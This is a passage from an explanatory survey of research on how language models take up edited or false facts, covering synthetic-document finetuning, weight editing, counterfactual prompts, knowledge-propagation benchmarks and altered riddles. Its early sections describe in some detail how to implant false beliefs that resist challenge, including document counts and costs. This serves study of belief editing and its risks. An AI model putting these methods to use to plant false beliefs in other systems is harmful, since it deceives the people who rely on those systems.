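The process starts with what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the edited fact is true. It includes background, reasons for the fact and some of its implications. It also specifies details that the fact alone leaves open, since one edited fact is consistent with several edited worlds, as with the nationalities of Obama and Trudeau. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same.

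A language model then lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises examples of each. A full set contains 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs around $80 per fact. Besides the 450°F baking temperature, the documents about cakes recommend frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter.

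A model trained only on such documents tends to bring up the fact where it doesn't belong. One model that had learned a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document so the model would learn to focus on the subject only after the tag. The trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

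The experiments covered 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing, because the model's training data ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
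| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The cake fact counts as egregious, so it is one of the harder cases. The probability the original model gave the false version predicted fairly well how firmly the documents would implant it.

### How far the fact spreads

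Slocum and colleagues compared the documents with two ways of making the same change that take less compute. One was a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 prompts arguing for it as convincingly as possible and kept the best. The other was AlphaEdit, the editor that protects existing keys, which they applied separately to each claim in the universe context.

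Three tests measured how far each change reached. In downstream tasks, the model did a job where the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. Questions about causal implications covered something the fact would affect, such as safety rules on temperature in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the fact. In Fermi estimates, the model had to roughly calculate an unfamiliar quantity, such as the bakeries' maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

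On downstream tasks, the prompted model and the document-trained model both used the false facts at high rates, except for the egregious ones. Both also used them to answer the causal questions and make the Fermi estimates. The AlphaEdit model mostly failed on all three tests. The unedited model also scored high on events after its cutoff, because the false versions were often less surprising than the true ones. High scores on those facts are therefore weak evidence that a false fact spread to the model's other reasoning.

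AlphaEdit was working outside the conditions it was designed for. It needs a short subject and a short new value, and a claim like "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%" has neither. If the subject in the edit is only "the amendment", the model can't connect it to the other edits. If the subject includes the context, the key contains information about the whole phrase and no longer identifies the subject cleanly. Slocum and colleagues tried many rewordings of each claim, but none helped consistently. The comparison is still relevant to updating, because real changes are often this complicated.

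These scores are not propagation rates, however. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false account, and Slocum and colleagues excluded answers it found ambiguous. For Fermi estimates, the judge's instructions required an answer to include specific details of the false account, such as 450°F, to count as fitting it. A larger maintenance budget alone would not count, and nobody worked out how much larger it should be. A model could therefore pass by citing the new temperature while giving the same budget as in the original world.

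Something similar seems to have happened with another of the false facts, that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, which are proportions related to the golden ratio. The models were asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The AlphaEdit model estimated $23.4 million without mentioning the effect. The prompted model estimated $23 million and cited the effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes. The document-trained model estimated $66 million, but that included $12.7 million of income from research partnerships, which was not part of the question. It is hard to say which total would be right if the false fact were true.

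The variety of the documents strongly affected how far the fact spread. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but far worse on the tests of reach. So a model can be trained on a fact tens of thousands of times and still learn something close to a local patch.

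### Whether the fact survives a challenge

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from a model's original training. It has three parts: the fact's reach, whether the model keeps asserting it under pressure, and whether the model's hidden states represent it as true.

The prompted model abandoned the false facts much more readily under pressure. One false fact was that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they actually rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had just taught it something false and asked it to answer from common sense. The document-trained model still gave the false result, while the prompted model gave the true one. When a second language model attacked the false account in a debate over several turns, the document-trained model defended it with details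 such as high turnout in rural counties, but the prompted model ended by apologising for contradictions in its story. The same difference appeared across most of the facts, though the documents were less effective for some egregious ones.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. Slocum and colleagues taught six of the facts to Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that writes a chain of thought before answering, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one chain of thought about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

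A model can hold an implanted fact this firmly without having made a global update. Slocum and colleagues also confronted the models with true facts that contradict the implanted one. The document-trained models generally kept the implanted fact and said vaguely that a more nuanced view would reconcile it with the true ones. If training had revised everything that conflicts with the implanted fact, the models would have had less to reconcile.

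The document-trained models asserted the false fact much less often when a simulated web search put the full true account in their prompt. A search that returned the false account shifted the original model toward the false fact about as easily, so this result probably reflects how strongly models follow search results in general.

Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. This kind of training therefore largely fails to make the distinction between trusted and untrusted sources that Hase and colleagues described.

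Slocum and colleagues looked inside the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. For both the prompted and the document-trained models, the probe usually classed the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts.

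In a harder test, the researchers used the same method to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, holding out one fact each time for testing. The probes correctly classified most of the false facts as false. They missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. This does not prove that the model treats the detected facts as false, because a probe can pick up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which use words like "surprising" more often than ordinary text does.

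### A law of gravity that depends on the question

The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was false, it correctly picked out the law.

To update globally on the false law of gravity, a model would have to revise nearly everything it has learned about the solar system. Under the false law, the force between two bodies falls to an eighth, rather than a quarter, when the distance between them doubles. For circular orbits, the time a planet takes to go round the Sun then grows with the square of its distance, rather than with the distance to the power of 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stays the same, Jupiter's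 goes from 11.9 Earth years to 27. Its orbit would not last anyway, because under an inverse cube law the slightest disturbance sends a planet spiralling inwards or drifting away.

The model can solve a physics problem with one formula and its consequences, without using the rest of its knowledge of astronomy. A request to find the error implies that the text contains one, and the inverse cube law is the claim that conflicts with the most other knowledge. The original law was evidently still in the weights. When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether the true or false account was more likely, the egregious false facts did poorly there too. The same request to find an error did not lead the model to state the truth about Kansas, where the false account conflicted with much less knowledge.

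Slocum and colleagues also found that models were sometimes better at rejecting an implanted fact when told that another model had written the text than when told they had written it themselves.

The gravity result doesn't fit any row of the concert table. Conclusions that depend on the edited fact change with it in one kind of task, but in another the edited fact itself disappears. A tester who set only physics problems might record a global update.

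### How a trained fact reaches its implications

The reason documents succeed where edits to a single layer fail depends on where training stores a fact and what the rest of the network can do with it. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt propose an account they call extractive structures. Suppose a model trains on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and can then output "Japanese" when asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. The informative components of the network store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components must supply the input that retrieves it, here a representation of John Doe, and downstream components must turn the result, Tokyo, into the answer, Japanese.

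Feng and colleagues tested this on OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, with 20 invented people and 20 cities. The new fact was either the first or the second hop of a two-hop question. The Tokyo example is the first kind. In the second kind, the model learned which person was associated with a city, and the question identified the city by a landmark. They then repeated the training while holding some layers fixed, so that the model had to store the fact in the other layers. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is best and an untrained model scores about 9.

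| Layers held fixed | New fact as first hop: the fact | New fact as first hop: its implication | New fact as second hop: the fact | New fact as second hop: its implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two-thirds | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model recalls the fact perfectly in every row. Whether it can also draw the implication depends on which layers hold the fact. This matches what He and colleagues found when they moved ROME edits between layers. Ordinary training can change all the layers at once, which may be one reason facts learned that way generalize further than facts edited into one layer.

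Feng and colleagues suggest that a model acquires the downstream components when it is trained on an implication of a fact it already knows, because training then reinforces any connection from the stored fact to the implication. If so, the order of the training data should matter. When every implication comes before the fact behind it, the model has no stored fact to connect to and can only memorise the implication.

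To test the prediction, the researchers needed a connection that OLMo had never seen, so they invented two relations. A person "daxes" a city and "wugs" an animal, and each city has its own animal. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then anyone who daxes Tokyo also wugs the tiger. The model trained on facts (who daxes which city) and their implications (who wugs which animal) for 80 names, then on the facts alone for 20 new names. It learned both the facts and the implications for the first 80 names, regardless of which came first. But it worked out the new names' animals only if the original facts had come before their implications or been mixed in with them. When the implications had come first, it learned which cities the new people daxed but could not infer their animals.

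On this account, training on the cake documents should change the model's answers about the maintenance budget if its original training contained enough cases in which hotter equipment wore out sooner. If the model never learned the connection between temperature and some other consequence, its answers about that consequence shouldn't change, however many documents repeat the temperature. The experiments used small sets of artificial facts, so extending their results to 40,000 documents about baking is a guess, but it would explain why repetition alone has so little effect.

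### Consequences taught and consequences derived

One objection to the results with documents is that the documents state many of the false fact's consequences. The universe context includes some, and the model that writes the documents adds more. Much of the updating may therefore happen before training, as it does with ChainEdit's rules, and the trained model may only be repeating the result.

The transcripts give this objection some support. One question was whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology. The model trained on the false fact about Fibonacci ratios recommended them, citing research from 2018, brain scans at Stanford, a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%, and an analysis of 14 million trades. All four come from the universe context. Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents help because they force the model to integrate the fact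 with the rest of its knowledge, but they may also help because they state more of the fact's consequences. Their tests don't separate the consequences that appear in the documents from those that don't, a distinction that Liu and colleagues did make for RippleEdits.

Recall of the documents can't explain everything, though. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false facts just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so they weren't simply repeating the wording. This result covers only direct questions about the facts, not questions about their consequences.

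Feng and colleagues' experiments with invented relations suggest that training on stated consequences teaches a model both specific answers and a connection it can apply to other facts. They isolated the weight changes that came from learning the implications of one set of facts, and added them to a model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the implications of those different facts, which the model had not been trained on, improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The original implications, which were now wrong, also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30. So the model had memorised some answers but had mostly learned the connection. With the cake, one could measure the two effects by removing every mention of oven wear from the documents and then asking the model about oven maintenance.

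A later method tests facts that no training document covers. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and questioned the model about it. Their belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

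On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model used a new fact nearly as often as a model trained on 10,000 documents about that fact alone, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It also kept most of its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which the models trained on a single fact had lost. In this setting at least, a model can use a fact in its reasoning without being trained on documents that spell out that fact's consequences.

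Many of the consequences were easy to work out, however. For the false fact that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, the model had to give the number of years between Facebook's founding and this event, which takes one subtraction. Others left room for the model to invent details. Given a tag with the false fact that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925, a model trained in the same way from OLMo-2-7B described a Pacific route that opened in 1923 and a matching passenger list. These details are consistent with the edited fact but don't follow from it.

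The model also held the new facts less firmly than facts taught through their own documents. It abandoned them more often when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said the opposite, and it did worse on questions that assumed the original facts. One such question was about the best ferry routes for seeing New York's skyline, after the tag had placed the city in the Himalayas.

The rise from 0.09 to 0.86 probably overstates the gain in reach. In a smaller test with 80 new facts, the original Qwen3-8B already went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but most of those answers said where the fact came from, so its belief rate was 0.08. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new facts after training, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it also named the source. Sutradhar and Roger count such answers as failures because they want a model that treats the fact as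 its own knowledge. But a model that names its source and then draws the right conclusions has still updated.

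## Stating a false premise in the prompt: Paris placed in Italy

Stating a change in the prompt takes one sentence and doesn't alter the weights. It can also work better than editing the weights. On LLaMA-7B, for example, an "Imagine that" prompt scored 29 points higher than ROME. But the original fact remains in the weights, so the model has to ignore it for one question while still using nearly everything else it has learned.

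*LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must suppress the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. The paper calls these abilities contextual override and selective retrieval. A model that fails to override the first fact answers "France". A model that suppresses too much also loses the connection between the tower and Paris, so it can't infer the answer.

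When a prompt says that Paris is in Italy and asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, either answer is hard to interpret. A model that answers "France" may have ignored the premise or applied it only to Paris, and a second question, such as which country Paris is in, can distinguish the two. A model that answers "Italy" may have reasoned from the premise or just repeated the only country in the prompt, which is the flaw Liu and colleagues found in RippleEdits. Asking what language the signs at the tower would be in rules out such repetition, because "Italian" isn't in the prompt.

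### Copying against recall

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early study, looked at what happens inside a model when the prompt and the weights disagree. One prompt given to GPT-2 consisted of the word "Redefine", the false statement that Google developed the iPhone, and the same sentence again with the company missing. The model could copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights. Across 10,000 such prompts, it favoured the copied answer 96% of the time.

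Most of the competition took place in the attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. The most active heads all drew on the position of the false answer, "Google", whether they shifted the output towards "Google" or "Apple". Those that shifted it towards "Apple" did so mainly by making "Google" less likely. Increasing just a few attention values strengthened recall substantially. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found far less specialisation among the heads of the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

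GPT-2's 96% score covers only the edited fact, so a model that changed nothing else could achieve it. The score also doesn't mean that all facts are equally easy to override. A keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), describes tests in which false text in the prompt overrode permanent facts more easily than facts that change regularly. Most users need the opposite, because the facts that change are the ones that go out of date.

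### Rain that spreads deserts

Yamin and colleagues tested consequences using causes and effects instead of landmarks. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about causation. They used four kinds of premise. The table shows the model's approximate accuracy when it reasoned in writing, before and after they fine-tuned it on 160 worked examples; guessing would score 50%.

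| Premise | Example | Question | Written reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | Above 95% | Near 100% |
| Additive | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 80% | 85% |
| Contradictory | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | 75% |
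| Irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | 75% | 90% |

When given a contradictory premise, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and its answers switched between the stored fact and the supplied one. Yamin and colleagues describe two recurring failures, ignoring the context and overfitting to it. The results for irrelevant premises, such as a statement about fatty food in a question about whether rain causes floods, suggest overfitting. GPT-4o got only about 65% of these questions right without written reasoning.

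The prompt's wording may explain some of these errors. Yamin and colleagues asked whether, "given this statement", one event "logically" causes another. If that means "does it follow from this statement?", "no" is a reasonable answer to the question about floods. For the contradictory premises, they treat the new effect of rain as replacing the old one, but they don't state this in the prompt, and rain could in principle spread deserts and still water crops. If a model kept both effects, several answers would be defensible.

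Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's scores but made Llama 3.1 8B worse when the premise was irrelevant. To find out why, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on an invented network of facts until it could chain two facts correctly more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions that began with a false premise. The premise changed the first fact in the chain in a third of the questions, the second fact in another third, and neither in the rest.

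The Paris question is of the second kind, where the answer is always the thing named in the premise. The small model quickly learned to repeat that name. It never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of its training examples had irrelevant premises. An equivalent mistake would be to answer that Big Ben is in Italy because the premise places Paris there.

When Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on questions with irrelevant premises, it scored almost perfectly, so the new question format was not the cause of its failure. The model had failed to learn when to apply the premise. It did learn this when its original training included false-premise questions, and learned it faster when a special marker identified them, but it then learned ordinary facts more slowly.

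### Supplying the facts a model lacks

These experiments assume that the model has learned the fact the premise contradicts. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) check this first in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. Their benchmark, TRACK, also uses true facts, so there is no good reason for a model to reject them.

TRACK breaks each question into the separate facts needed to answer it, four or five on average, and asks the model about each one ten times. If the right answer is the most common response, the fact counts as known. The model then attempts the whole question twice, once unaided and once with the facts it lacked. There are 500 questions in each of three scenarios:

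- WIKI questions chain facts from Wikidata, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model whose training ended too early may still have Rishi Sunak in office instead of Keir Starmer.
- CODE questions ask for a program that uses particular software libraries. The model may use a function that a newer version has dropped, such as `df.append` where it should now use `pd.concat`.
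- MATH questions need several steps. To find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6, one step is to work out that a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and one leg of 3 has another leg of 4. The area is then 12.

Only the first two scenarios involve facts that change. In MATH, the supplied "fact" is a hint about a step the model got wrong.

Feng, Chen and colleagues check whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning contains every required fact. Their strictest score requires both. The table gives this score as a percentage, first without the missing facts in the prompt and then with them. The margins of error are mostly three to four points.

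| Model | WIKI | CODE | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

The facts helped Qwen and GPT a lot on WIKI and made little difference almost everywhere else. The falls in this table are too small to support the claim, emphasised by Feng, Chen and colleagues, that supplying facts can make performance worse than supplying none. The clearest fall in accuracy came with MeLLo, a method from Zhong and colleagues that stores the new facts outside the model and splits each question into parts. With MeLLo, Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy fell from 32.6% to 22.0% on WIKI and from 40.4% to 23.4% on MATH. But MeLLo also changes how the model works through the question, so the facts themselves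 may not have caused the fall.

Another apparent drop is mostly a result of the scoring. When Qwen-3 1.7B received the facts and more time to think, its share of right answers on MATH rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. Its strict score fell from 48.3% to 7.1% because its reasoning no longer contained all the facts the judge checked for.

There is stronger evidence that adding more facts does harm. Feng, Chen and colleagues pooled the missing facts from 10, 100 and then all 500 questions, so each prompt also contained facts meant for other questions. On WIKI, the strict score for Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 59.3%, 46.7% and 22.2%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at about 70%, and OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini stayed close to 80%. Since the extra facts were irrelevant, this measures how well a model finds the right facts in a long list. It doesn't show that a model copes worse when more of its beliefs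 about one subject are wrong.

### Taking in a fact and reasoning with it

A model has made a local patch only if it accepts the new fact but fails to work out what follows from it. Several researchers test these two steps separately. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) presents logic problems with premises rewritten to violate common sense, and includes a check that asks the model whether the original or the rewritten premise is true. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give models separate scores for identifying what has changed and for working out the result. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) draws the same distinction.

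TRACK also scores answers and reasoning separately. With the missing facts in the prompt, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34.0% of WIKI questions correctly, but its reasoning contained all the required facts only 13.2% of the time. So more than half of its right answers came from incomplete or outdated reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues suggest that some were coincidences, for example when the spouses of a former president and the current one were born in the same place.

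The opposite pattern, a wrong answer despite having all the facts, was common in CODE. The reasoning of o4-mini contained every required fact 77.0% of the time but met the strict standard only 40.6% of the time, so its program failed nearly half the time even when it had all the facts right. On WIKI the two figures were almost the same, at 79.9% and 79.6%.

Not every CODE failure is a local patch, because a program can use the new function correctly and still fail from a bug unrelated to the old version of the library. On WIKI, a local patch would usually appear in TRACK as a missing fact. If a model accepts that Starmer is prime minister but then gives the birthplace of Sunak's wife, it has made a local patch, but the scoring records only that the reasoning lacks the right spouse. Counting local patches would require checking whether each wrong answer was correct in the original world, as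 Cohen and colleagues did for RippleEdits.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

A model needs stored knowledge to answer the Paris question, but that knowledge also gets in the way. Logic problems can state everything the model needs in the prompt, so it only has to keep its stored knowledge from interfering. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar et al., 2025) introduces CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 such problems. They are based on nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half the statements get the order right, and half reverse it, for example by saying that all cats are Siamese. The model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true.

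Researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on CounterLogic and five other sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy fell from 72% when the conclusion agreed with what the models had learned to 58% when it didn't, even though the instructions told the models to use only the premises and ignore whether they were true. The comparison covers valid arguments, so a model could show this drop simply by rejecting any conclusion that is false in the real world. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

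On CounterLogic, the gap depended heavily on the form of the argument. It was small for simple steps like "if A then B; A; therefore B", but about 32 points for arguments like "A or B; not A; therefore B". An example of the second form is "Either pigs are birds or cows are fish. Pigs are not birds. Therefore, cows are fish."

Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap. If a model had some chance of reverting to the original world at each step, it should have reverted more often in longer chains. The result fits better with a bias that acts once, perhaps when the model judges whether the conclusion sounds right. Joishy and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a conflict at the start that the model never resolves.

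Their remedy, Flag & Reason, first has the model judge whether the statement is true in the real world, and then whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, but it had no effect when both requests were in a single prompt. Joishy and colleagues think that the separate step helps the model keep its knowledge apart from the premises. It may also make the task clearer, because a model that has just judged whether the statement is true can infer that the next question is about something else.

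### When the real-world answer is the right one

A model that falls back on its own knowledge may be giving the answer the person wants. Someone who asks whether all cats are Siamese usually wants the truth, whatever the preceding text says. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) uses CounterLogic to set up such cases. The record of an earlier exchange is about whether a conclusion is valid, while the new question is about whether it is true. Both use the same premises, but in many cases the right answers differ.

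Some developers want a model to trust its own knowledge over the text it is given. *FutureBench* (2026) includes prompts that warn the model about misleading text and tell it that "your own knowledge takes precedence over the provided context". A model that gets such a prompt, reads a document placing Paris in Italy, and still puts the Eiffel Tower in France is following the developer's instruction.

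The same instruction would defeat the purpose of TRACK. A model whose training ended under Sunak would treat the news about Starmer as probably wrong and keep naming Sunak as prime minister. The false claim about Paris and the true one about Starmer both contradict what the model has learned, so it needs a date or a trusted source to tell them apart. The editing tests that Hase and colleagues criticised provide neither. Feng, Chen and colleagues accept that a model that excels on TRACK could be easier to mislead, but argue that models must first be able to use trustworthy information reliably.

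This objection is stronger for some tests than for others. It doesn't excuse the results of Joishy and colleagues, who gave instructions to use only the premises. It also doesn't apply to the Paris question, where the word "if" marks the premise as a supposition. It applies better to GPT-4o's answers about rain. When Yamin and colleagues asked for an answer without written reasoning, their prompt began with "Assume that" but ended with an instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context". A model could reasonably treat that as permission to use information about rain from its training.

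### Working out what the prompt leaves unsaid

So far, the prompt has stated the change and the weights or the prompt have supplied the rest. Sometimes a model also has to infer a fact that neither contains. In Pearl's method this is the first step, before making the change and recomputing. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that most tests of counterfactual reasoning skip it, because they give the model all the information it needs. They test it with programs that contain a hidden variable, like this one, slightly simplified from their paper:

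```
def f(x):
    r = random.randint(2, 8)    # the model never sees this value
    if x > 15:
        if r < 5:
            return x + r
        return r * x
    return r - x
```

Suppose the program received x = 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned for x = 10, with everything else the same? Since 20 is greater than 15, the result was either 20 + r or 20 × r. No whole number multiplied by 20 gives 23, so the program must have added, and r = 3. With x = 10, the program runs its last line instead and returns 3 − 10 = −7.

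A model can fail to update correctly here in different ways. If it finds r = 3 and changes x, but keeps adding because the program added last time, it gets 13. That is a local patch, because the choice of calculation also depended on x. If it assumes that r is 5, it gets −5. In that case it follows the change through correctly, but from an invented value of r. Vashishtha and colleagues found models making this second mistake when a problem looked too complex. Others listed every possible value of r or split the problem into needless cases.

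To isolate the inference step, researchers gave models the same problems with the hidden value revealed. For strong models of 2025 such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy was 25–40% lower when the value was hidden. Accuracy was also lower on word problems with a hidden value. In one, catering trays cost $68 each before a 14% discount, plus an unstated fee per tray, and the total for six trays is $353.88. The discounted trays account for $350.88, so the fee is 50 cents per tray, and eleven trays would cost $648.78. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when the prompt stated the hidden amount and 68.6% when it didn't.

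Vashishtha and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to small Qwen2.5 models in two ways. In supervised training, the models learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. In reinforcement learning, they produced their own solutions and received a reward only when the final answers were exactly right. Both kinds of training used only short programs built from if-else conditions. The table shows the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter model got completely right.

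| Type of program | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden variables | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Supervised training helped most with programs like those in the training set and not at all with loops. Reinforcement learning generalized better and, unlike supervised training, also improved scores on the word problems. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, got 44.4% of the short programs right after supervised training and only 20.2% after reinforcement learning.

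As with the small model that learned to repeat the name in the premise, training on examples taught a procedure that worked on many of those examples but failed elsewhere. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught a more general procedure. When o4-mini graded the written solutions, the models trained this way were the most likely to infer the hidden value and then recompute. With loops, they tended to follow the right plan but make arithmetic mistakes, which may be why the score was still only 8.1%.

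### Short suppositions and long ones

By 2026, the strongest models had few problems with short suppositions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on IfQA, a 2023 set of short-answer questions that each begin with a false supposition. All six scored between 89.7% and 93.0%. GPT-4o's trouble with deserts and cactuses is therefore a poor guide to how newer models handle a question like the one about Paris.

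The same models did worse when a supposition had many consequences and no single right answer, as with "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" Wang and colleagues collected 220 such questions. They used GPT-5.4 to break each response into a chain of causes and effects, check whether the response explained each link, and score whether it kept to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, and the lowest score was 52.0. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the models in the same order.

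A response loses points for leaving a link unexplained even if the consequence is plausible, so these figures are not propagation rates. The breakdown of errors is more informative. Among GPT-5.5's weaker responses, 14.5% drifted from the premise and 49.3% had gaps in the causal chain. For the other five models, 30–39% of weaker responses drifted and 60–70% had gaps. The models usually kept to the premise that smartphones had never caught on, and more often failed to explain how one consequence led to the next.

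## Changing one condition of a well-known puzzle

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. Language models often still give a trick answer to altered riddles like this one. Unlike a false premise about Paris, which conflicts with a stored fact, an altered riddle conflicts with a stored solution, which the model can repeat as its whole answer without any reasoning.

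### Riddles that have lost their trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which works because they are a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people, and the original answer would leave one fish over.

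The cowboy riddle is less clear, because the horse could still be named Friday if the cowboy leaves on Monday. In the version that Fascendini and colleagues tested, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. In their main results, they counted a horse named Sunday as correct, and they did the same for other altered riddles where the trick answer still made sense.

Nine models answered each riddle ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They were right 84.9% of the time on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people answered six riddles each and were right 50.5% of the time on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

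Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the comparison is partly between solvers who have a stored answer and solvers who don't. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer too quickly.

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the percentage of riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, next to its accuracy.

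| Model | Originals reproduced | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

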